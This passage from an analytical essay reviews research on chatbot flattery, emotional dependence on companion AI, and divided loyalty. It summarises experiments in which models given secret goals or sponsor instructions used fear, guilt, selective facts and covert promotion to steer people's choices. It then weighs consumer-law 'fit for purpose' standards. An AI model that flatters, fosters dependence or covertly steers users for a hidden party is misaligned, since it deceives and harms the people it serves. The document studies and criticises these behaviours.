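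The live experiment is the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret. According to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these quarrels, so some people in the second group may have felt guilty for no reason. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict sways people, but without a neutral chatbot for comparison, we can't say how much of the gap between the groups was due to flattery. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because the agreeable reply contradicted an independent judgement.

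The team tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer ones, so the figures for how often chatbots flatter people may be out of date. The findings about how people respond to flattery should last longer, because they depend on what the reply says rather than on which model produced it.

### When reliance becomes dependence

A translator who checks every draft with a chatbot relies on it and would be annoyed if it stopped working. Dependence goes beyond this kind of reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines emotional dependence by distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

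Sharma and colleagues grade dependence by how well someone copes without the chatbot. In mild cases, people habitually check it or feel uneasy without it, but they manage. In moderate cases they have difficulty functioning, and in severe cases they can't get through the day. One group of users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, down to "should I shower or eat first".

People can lose a skill without becoming dependent in a worrying way. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation may no longer be able to steer by the stars, but are no worse off. Distress is also an imperfect sign of worrying dependence, since people get upset when their glasses break or a good friend moves away.

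Another sign of dependence comes from research on addiction, which separates liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in people who talk to chatbots. Testing for this pattern is useful because it doesn't count people as dependent merely for being fond of a product that still benefits them.

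### Four weeks of daily conversation

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

After adjusting for time spent, estimated dependence was lowest with the engaging voice, the most human-like version. Compared with text, it was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice and 0.07 points lower with the neutral one, on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences are small, and the adjustment may make the engaging voice look better than it was, because that voice also kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). People who had personal conversations ended up slightly less dependent, but slightly lonelier,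 than people who could choose any topic.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

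Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth more precisely. They identified a pattern in the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added different amounts of it, written λ, as the model wrote its replies. At λ = 1 the chatbot was extremely personal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which each person talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

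The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions better. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over time, and faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about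 feelings rather than politics.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect also faded. After a month, they had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). A month of warmth therefore seems to do people in general little good or harm.

"Dependence" may be too strong a word for what happened. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad about losing a daily conversation is not a disorder. The study also looked at the general public, so it provides little evidence about the people at greatest risk.

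Attachment was strongest at about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of about 0.3, up from earlier years. If flattery works the same way, users can be relied on to reject another update like the one in April 2025, but not a more moderate one.

There is less evidence about longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked continued companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. The study also didn't assign people to use the app or give it up, so unhappier people may have withdrawn from others and kept talking to it.

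### Asking the chatbot to decide

To find out what users do outside trials, Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

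The users were mostly willing participants. People asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", got a firm answer and came back with another question. Some had Claude write their messages to a romantic interest word for word and tell them when to press send. When false beliefs were involved, Claude more often endorsed what the user already suspected than made something up. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk also received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

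The figures are approximate. The grader came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The team, which includes Anthropic employees, saw only single conversations, not the rest of users' lives, and mainly measured the potential for harm. Only 0.048% of conversations contained signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018% that someone had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them.

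### The evidence that companions help

Chatbots can also help people, and the evidence is strongest for those built to treat a particular problem. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds promising but mixed results from trials of chatbots that deliver structured therapy for conditions such as depression. It rates the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness as "emerging" where it comes from experiments or studies that follow people over time, and as preliminary otherwise.

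Several encouraging studies involve older people, many of whom live alone. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports that people over 75 were significantly less lonely after using Amazon's Alexa. It also describes a study in which a robot parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up reduced loneliness compared with a control group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent smart speaker users were less lonely two months later. In a 12-week study of 50 people with chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced programme of conversations with a voice assistant.

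Most of these studies were small, and some had no control group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials of loneliness, with 190 people in total. On average, people with an AI system or robot were 0.67 standard deviations less lonely, which would be a substantial benefit. But the confidence interval ran from 2.57 standard deviations less lonely to 1.23 more, so the trials are compatible with anything from a huge benefit to serious harm.

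Julian De Freitas, whose team studied the manipulative farewells, also led a 2024 paper called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, cite it among the evidence that many people benefit from these products, and add that chatbots may have helped to prevent some suicides. The same companion can ease someone's loneliness for an evening and then make it hard for them to end the conversation.

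The benefits may also depend on whether the person has anyone else to talk to. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably did. A warm chatbot could have no average benefit for them and still help a housebound widow. An average of zero is also consistent with some people gaining while others lost.

### Whether it is paternalism to withhold what people want

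Adults are free to choose their company, even if it is bad for them. If a woman enjoys an hour of compliments every evening and knows that software produces them, stopping them for her own good treats her as unfit to run her own life. Some research on users supports this charge of paternalism. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) finds little evidence for the stereotype that people who become close to chatbots are socially inadequate. Users typically know that they are talking to a machine, set their own limits, and often have chatbots in addition to friends. According to Teo and colleagues, seeking this kind of companionship can itself be an exercise of autonomy.

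The usual reply to companies that point to their users' enthusiasm is that the product helped create it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Fraser and colleagues also worry that this gives companies the power to influence people through relationships the companies control.

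Taken alone, this reply would discredit most tastes, because most come from experience. Piano lessons make people want to play the piano, yet a pupil can still consent to a second lesson. What people get in return matters, and so does whether they would still approve if they knew how they had acquired the taste. The pupil learns to play, whereas some of the people in the trial wanted more of something that they enjoyed less, and on average it had not improved their health. Their wish for more is therefore weak evidence that the product is good for them, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to overrule it.

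Giving users a candid answer instead of flattery is often not paternalistic, because a candid answer is what they asked for. A man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his sister wants to know whether he was. Flattery may delight him, but it doesn't answer his question. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the other one, so they had not knowingly chosen flattery. Someone who asks for a pep talk before a job interview is different, because she wants encouragement and knows that she is getting it.

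The charge of paternalism is strongest when people know what they are getting and still want it after thinking it over. Suppose a widower spends his evenings with an AI companion, understands what it is and prefers it to the bridge club. None of the trials gives anyone good grounds for taking it away. If he also stopped visiting his daughter, a friend would probably mention it and then leave the decision to him, and the companion could do the same. But the choice is less clearly his own if the provider trained the companion to maximise his time in the app and it learned to make his daughter sound tiresome.

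## Advice that serves someone other than the user

An AI system has *divided loyalty* when it speaks as the user's helper while working towards a goal that nobody has told the user about. A companion app that criticises a man's daughter to keep him talking serves its provider while sounding like his friend. Assistants can do the same with routine questions. Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot where to put £5,000 that she will need in two years. It compares two funds in the tone of a patient adviser and recommends the one that pays the bank a commission, because the bank has instructed it to.

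The woman can complain that she took the chatbot's reply for advice when it was partly a sales pitch, even if every sentence in it was true and none flattered her or appealed to guilt. If she had known, she would have asked more about the other fund.

### What human advisers owe their clients

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. They must not let their own interests, or anyone else's, affect their advice unless the client knows about the conflict and agrees to it. The duty exists because clients usually lack the expertise to check the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension is in much the same position, so there is a good case for expecting similar loyalty.

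The comparison with a solicitor fails in some respects. A solicitor who betrays a client can lose her licence, income and reputation. A chatbot can't be penalised in this way, so the duty would have to fall on the provider, whose staff never see most of the conversations. A solicitor's job also has fairly clear limits, whereas a general assistant may be asked about a pension, a recipe and a pair of shoes in one conversation. Nobody expects staff in a shoe shop to recommend a competitor, so it is hard to say where in such a conversation the duty would begin.

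Scale is another difference, but it strengthens the case for a duty. A dishonest adviser can mislead only the clients he has time to see. A provider can change the advice that millions of people receive by adding one sentence to the model's standing instructions, and each person sees only their own conversation.

### Ten thousand people and a model with a secret goal

Divided loyalty can cause the woman process harm even if the fund does well, and it can also cause outcome harm if she loses money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a team at Google DeepMind tried to measure both kinds of harm in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India.

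Each person considered one of three subjects: a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition; how to split an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one; or which of two food supplements to take. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated their view again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on their investment plan. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but people did not know this until afterwards.

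The team assigned people at random to one of three conditions.

- **Ordered to manipulate.** Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a secret side to argue for, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Given only the goal.** The same model had a secret side to argue for but no orders about cues. Its instructions told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- **Cards.** People talked to no model and turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.

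The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt other sources or their own perception. In the policy conversations, the only ones checked for cues, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Another language model identified the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set of borderline ones.

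In a further test with simulated users, the rates of manipulative behaviour were 64.5% when the model was ordered to manipulate, 22.3% when it was given only a secret goal, and 1.9% when it had no side to argue for and just had to help the user decide. A secret goal therefore seems to produce some manipulative behaviour even when nobody asks for it.

The next table shows how many people switched sides after starting on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The figures are calculated from the number of people in each group.

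| Subject | Ordered to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The model had its strongest effects on investments, where about 60% of people who had talked to either version staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who had seen the cards. Its effects were weakest on supplements, where only about one in ten people in each group gave up part of the bonus for a trial supply. The supplement cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other customers. People also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

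Orders to manipulate often made no significant difference to the outcome. The team compared the two versions of the model on four outcomes for each of the three subjects, and only three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. In those three, the version with orders was more effective. Results from India differed from the British and American ones in almost every comparison.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with *less* change of mind, while blaming another group and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the causation may partly be reversed, because a model may use guilt only after a person has refused to change their mind. They are still a reason not to treat the number of cues as a measure of influence. Automated tests without human participants can count cues, but they cannot show whether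 anybody changes their mind.

### Persuasion or manipulation

The outcome figures count every change of mind, whether fear or a sound argument caused it, so they do not show how many people the model manipulated. Someone who moved money to the steady fund after a clear explanation of risk counts the same as someone who moved it in a panic. The team therefore calls its measure "persuasive efficacy". The researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the investment task better than cards did.

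On Gorin's account, though, the version with only a goal was manipulative throughout, however good its individual arguments were, because reasons did not determine which side it took. It argued for whichever fund the researchers had picked and would have argued for the other just as readily. Counting cues would not detect this kind of manipulation.

People in the investment experiments did not notice when the chatbot was serving someone else's interests. When asked whether its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves, they gave an average of 3.8 out of 5, whichever version they had used.

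To find out what the secret goal adds, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with and without one in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and 233 participants. Each person worked through three invented situations, either purchases or emotional problems such as a row with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For a shopper looking for a fitness tracker, for instance, one harmful option was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would take it over budget.

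People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One chatbot was neutral and was told to serve the user. The second was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, none for the good option, and 50 for either of the others. The third had the same incentives and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

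With the neutral chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of the purchases and 13% of the emotional problems. With the second chatbot, the figures were 61% and 42%. (The article's abstract gives 36% and 62% for purchases, which conflicts with its detailed results.) When shopping, 5% of people switched to the good option with the second chatbot, compared with 32% with the neutral one.

The list of strategies barely increased the number of harmful switches, much as orders to manipulate often added little in the DeepMind experiments. The chatbot with the list mostly used pleasant tactics, relying on charm and what the researchers call "pleasure induction" far more often than guilt. More than three-quarters of people found each of the two manipulative chatbots helpful. Some people said unprompted that the chatbot seemed to have its own motive, but rarely in the emotional conversations.

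These decisions were hypothetical and based on an imaginary customer's needs and budget, so people had less reason to resist than they would with their own money. Some of the harmful options also looked attractive without any help, as the neutral chatbot's 28% shows. But the gap between the chatbots is large and comes from a difference in their objectives, so this comparison is closer to the bank customer's problem than a comparison with cards is.

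### How facts persuade

If fear and guilt are poor tools for changing people's minds, the best evidence of what works better comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

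Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and those told to appeal to people's moral values moved them less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Persuasion depended on how much checkable information the model supplied, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

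The information became less accurate as the models supplied more of it, which weakens the case for calling this rational persuasion. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would make about 22 claims in a conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Nobody can check that many claims in nine minutes, so people would be yielding to the quantity of evidence without being able to tell which parts of it were sound.

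The inaccuracies do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. An adviser with divided loyalty therefore has little need to lie, since it can choose true facts that favour one side and leave out the rest. An AI adviser may also be better at this than any human salesman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

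Political opinions differ from purchases, and these participants were paid to discuss policy for several minutes, which many would not do in their spare time. They do, however, ask chatbots at length about things they want to buy.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they at first consisted of a company's name, logo and a link, in a section labelled "sponsored" below the chat. In October, OpenAI announced that it would also test pictures of sponsored products, starting with people who use ChatGPT to generate images. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans do not see advertisements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far.

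OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026). Someone who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation about the product with an agent that the business sponsors. A Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), adds that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

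If OpenAI keeps to these rules, the sponsored box does not divide the assistant's loyalty, because the advertisement is separate from the assistant's answer, like a newspaper advertisement printed beside an article. The problem arises when a sponsor can influence the answer itself.

### What happens when the adviser is also the advertisement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each person chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

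Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| How people met the sponsored books | Chose one | Identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
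| Chatbot had orders to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had orders to promote them without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the chatbot to sell had a very large effect, while simply replacing the search engine with a chatbot had little. All five models were about equally good at selling. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the openly promoting chatbot noticed any bias.

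The models praised the sponsored books, but conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model had made the alternatives sound worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. This bias is hard to catch because a reader who checked everything the chatbot said about the sponsored book might find nothing wrong. The bank's customer would face the same difficulty if her chatbot mentioned the other fund in one dull but accurate sentence.

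Labels made little difference. With them, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Labels may have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who had read a warning and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies the product but does not show people that the chatbot's reasoning is part of the advertisement. In a few replies, the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

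It is less clear that anyone was worse off. When the researchers offered people a dollar instead of the book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books the researchers had sponsored, about 5% of those who had used a chatbot that promoted them switched to the money, while hardly any of the search users did. A slightly less suitable novel causes little outcome harm in any case. The same technique could do serious harm if applied to a pension or a course of medicine, though people might also be more careful with those decisions.

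An earlier experiment, reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about whether people notice advertising. Researchers put personalised advertisements into a chatbot's replies. Between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that they were reading advertising. When the chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half said they had not noticed it. According to the summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants sometimes preferred the replies with undisclosed advertising.

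Users have one simple defence, which is a short request. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers instructed twelve models to favour sponsored products, then added a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words). The request removed the bias from every model's recommendations, but it did not work against sponsored products that were themselves harmful. But people have to suspect a bias before they think of asking, and most of the book buyers suspected nothing.

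### Whether advertising exploits friendship

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Mauricio Figueroa (2026), a legal scholar at Durham University, argues that companion apps deserve a stricter rule than shopping assistants. In his view, people talk to companions believing that the exchange is personal, not commercial, and they reveal more and are less guarded. A provider that slips a product into the conversation uses trust that people gave for another reason. Figueroa would therefore prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations. He is worried about paid apps as well as free ones.

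Consumer law in many countries already restricts disguised advertising, but Figueroa's concern is broader than disguise. One recommendation for a brand of tea does almost no economic damage. Across millions of conversations, he argues, such recommendations produce large profits and spoil the kind of conversation people came for. A user who knows that her companion sometimes recommends things for money has to wonder about all its advice, even advice with nothing to sell, such as to get some sleep.

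The experiments neither confirm nor refute this. The book buyers spent only about eleven minutes on the whole task, too little time to form a friendship, but the chatbot still steered them. This suggests that this kind of influence doesn't require trust built over months, but it doesn't show how much more influence such trust would give. The changes of mind after the book experiment do fit Figueroa's argument. People seem to resent promotion by a chatbot they have been talking to more than promotion in a list of search results.

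His argument is weaker when the user can see the advertising. The user may find a labelled advertisement in a box below the chat ugly, but it doesn't pass off a sales pitch as friendship. Labels inside the conversation are different, because a companion can truthfully say "this is an advertisement" and still use the user's affection, and everything it knows about her, to persuade her that she would love the product.

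### Who pays for free advice

Advertising pays for services that many people could not otherwise use. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents advertisements as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week, and reports that they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days of their launch. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) makes a similar economic case. It reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in 18 was paying. Without income beyond subscriptions, a provider might have to restrict the free version or make it worse, which would most hurt the people with the least money.

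This is a good defence of advertising, and television and newspapers have long relied on it. It also partly answers the comparison with solicitors, whose clients generally pay for their loyalty. But it does not justify concealment, since labelled advertisements also raise money. The paper on inserting advertisements accepts this and says that providers must mark where they insert them.

However, the box may raise less money than sponsored answers would. In the book experiment, a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles got more than twice as many people to choose them as one that only showed them first. A provider under pressure to cover its costs could therefore gain a lot by letting sponsors influence its answers, and few users would notice. If subscribers remained exempt, only people who could afford to pay would get advice without sponsors' influence.

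## What "fit for purpose" means for a conversational product

Sales law requires products to be *fit for purpose*, meaning that they must serve the purposes such products normally serve and any purpose the buyer has made known. Someone who buys a kettle that won't boil water can therefore return it without proving that the shop meant to cheat her. A rule like this could help people who talk to chatbots, because training can produce manipulative replies that nobody at the company intended.

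### From copper sheathing to apps

English courts once expected buyers to look after themselves, but they began to make exceptions for buyers who depended on the seller's knowledge. In Jones v Bright (1829), shipowners bought copper from a manufacturer to cover a hull, and the copper corroded within months instead of lasting years. The court held that a manufacturer who sells something for a particular purpose promises that it is fit for that purpose. In Priest v Last (1903), a man bought a hot-water bottle from a chemist, and it burst and scalded his wife. He hadn't said what it was for, but the court held that asking for a hot-water bottle made the purpose clear enough.

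Modern statutes still distinguish a product's ordinary purposes from a buyer's particular purpose. The official commentary on the US Uniform Commercial Code uses the example of shoes. Most shoes need only be fit for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller who knows a customer wants them for climbing mountains must supply a pair fit for climbing.

In Britain, the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* applies both tests to "digital content", which includes apps and other software. Under section 34, the content must be of a quality that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, given its description, its price and other relevant circumstances. Quality includes fitness for all the usual purposes of such content. Under section 35, the content must also be reasonably fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known before the contract, even an unusual one. This duty doesn't apply if the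 consumer doesn't rely on the trader's skill or judgement, or if it would be unreasonable to do so. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a parent who asks for educational software for a pre-school child and gets a program suitable only for older children.

Most big chatbot providers are foreign, but Trading Standards (2015) advises that the Act could apply to any trader who markets digital content to people living in the UK. Payment is a greater obstacle, because the rules cover digital content that a consumer pays for, or gets free with something else she has paid for (Taylor Wessing, 2015). A consumer who uses the free version of a chatbot therefore has no claim under them, even if the provider earns money by showing her advertisements.

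It is also uncertain whether a subscription chatbot is digital content or a service. According to the explanatory notes, even cloud software always sends some digital content to the customer's device. If a court nevertheless treated the replies as a service, the provider's main duty would be to use reasonable care and skill, and a user would have to prove carelessness.

The European Union avoids both problems in *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers digital services as well as digital content. Article 3 extends it to people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. Under the objective requirements in Article 8, a service must be fit for the normal purposes of services of its type and have the qualities consumers may reasonably expect. The subjective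 requirements in Article 7 add fitness for any particular purpose the consumer made known by the time of the contract, but only if the trader accepted that purpose. Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* also requires the trader's acceptance.

A free user in Dublin may therefore have rights that a free user in London lacks. These rights have little practical value, since there is no price to refund. If the provider doesn't fix the fault, the Dublin user's main remedy is to end the contract.

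The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. Section 2-314, as published by the New York State Senate, requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". Section 2-315, as reproduced on the online textbook site Open Casebook, applies when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that goods can meet the Section 2-314 standard without suiting the individual buyer.

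Both sections apply only to sales of goods, and a sale requires a price. American courts have often treated packaged software as goods but are less likely to treat an online subscription that way. Sellers can also exclude both warranties with suitable wording, though some states restrict this in consumer sales.

New Zealand law is more generous to consumers. The *Consumer Guarantees Act 1993* expressly counts computer software as goods, and it currently allows goods to be acquired by gift, so its guarantees may extend to a free app. Goods must be of a quality that a reasonable consumer would accept if they knew everything about them, including their hidden defects. This test works well for manipulation because such a consumer would know, for example, that a shopping assistant compliments everyone.

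| Law | Free products | Software | Whether sellers can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Rights Act | Only if they come with something paid for | Covered as "digital content", separately from goods | No |
| EU Directive 2019/770 | Yes, if the user provides personal data that the trader uses for other ends | Covered as digital content or a digital service | Only on specific points that the consumer separately accepts |
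| US Uniform Commercial Code | No | Disputed, especially for online services | Usually |
| New Zealand Consumer Guarantees Act | Apparently | Covered as goods | No, according to Consumer NZ |

### Why manipulation could make an assistant unfit

None of these statutes mentions manipulation. The argument that they could apply to it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A consumer product must serve its ordinary purposes and any purpose the buyer has declared.
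2. The purposes of an assistant include helping users towards their own ends.
3. Manipulation turns users away from those ends.
4. An assistant that manipulates its users is therefore, to that extent, unfit for its purpose.

Sales law supplies the first premise, at least for people who pay. The argument is attractive largely because it does not depend on what anyone at the company intended or knew. The other two premises are more open to dispute.

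People use conversational products for entertainment and company as well as to get things done. A horror game is supposed to frighten its players. Similarly, if a companion app's purpose is to entertain users or keep them company, an app that keeps a user talking until two in the morning is serving its purpose very well.

A defender of the second premise can answer that entertainment and company are among the user's own goals. She also has other goals, such as getting up for work, and the app can entertain her for an evening without interfering with them. This is fair, but it makes the premise harder to apply. A budgeting app that leads someone to overspend has plainly failed, but a companion app that leads someone to stay for another hour may be giving her exactly what she wanted. Her own words are the best guide to what she wants, so it matters whether she has said goodbye.

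**Assistants with no single purpose.** The British and European rules refer to purposes in the plural, which weakens any argument that a chatbot has no ordinary purpose because people ask it about everything from pensions to recipes and rashes. A penknife has to cut string and open bottles, and a working corkscrew doesn't make up for a useless blade. Ordinary purposes also change as people find new uses for a product, so once millions of people consult a chatbot about their health, its provider can hardly call that use unusual.

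The rule on particular purposes is of limited help because a buyer has to declare her purpose before or when she makes the contract. Most users of a general assistant explain what they want much later, one conversation at a time. A subscriber may have been paying for a year before she tells her chatbot that she is trying to save for a deposit on a flat. A court might treat each monthly renewal as a new contract, but she couldn't count on it.

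If fitness depends on what a product is for, a provider could protect itself by describing the product modestly. It might call its companion "an entertainment experience designed to keep you talking", and the companion could then count as fit for purpose however much it pleaded with users.

Such a description would be only one consideration. According to the notes on section 34, a reasonable person's expectations also depend on the price and on public statements about the product, which would include advertisements promising a friend who always has your back. In the EU, a provider can fall below the normal standard only if it specifically tells the consumer which feature falls short and the consumer separately agrees to it, so a clause in the terms would not be enough.

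Providers' descriptions can also raise expectations. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports on a bridal designer who bought a premium ChatGPT subscription for help with strategy and documents. She argues that because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an "assistant", she could reasonably expect accurate and suitably qualified answers. Her claim is untested, and as a business customer she would fall outside many consumer statutes.

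A US court has considered how customers would read a description of an AI subscription. Anthropic advertised one Claude plan as giving "5x more usage" than a cheaper one, but the plaintiffs calculated that subscribers got only about 3.5 times as much per week. In its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* in Kahn v. Anthropic (November 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the advertising plausibly misleading, even though an asterisk led to a qualification. It also rejected Anthropic's argument that the subscription was neither "goods" nor "services" under a California consumer statute. The case is about usage limits and at an early stage, so it doesn't establish what a chatbot's replies must be like.

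An honest and prominent description should still affect whether a product counts as fit for purpose. If a company sells "the rudest fitness coach in the world" and a customer buys it for that reason, he can't complain that it was rude.

**Users who want a push.** The runner who asks his AI fitness coach to pester him is a problem for some definitions of manipulation, but not for the standard of fitness for purpose. He has said what he wants the coach to do, and a coach that stopped after one mild reminder would fail to do it. But he only asked for help with going running, so his request doesn't justify pestering him when he wants to end his subscription.

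**Manipulation that helps.** The third premise is false if it means that manipulation always turns people away from what they want. The fitness coach that invents a rival, for example, may get its user running.

It is better to rely on buyers' reasonable expectations than to rescue the premise by adding that people always have the further aim of not being manipulated. That addition would make the premise true by definition and the argument circular. Most people who buy an AI fitness coach expect the other runners it mentions to exist, so the product can fall short of the standard even while it improves their health. The standard therefore easily covers outcome harm, but it covers process harm only where buyers can reasonably expect honest treatment.

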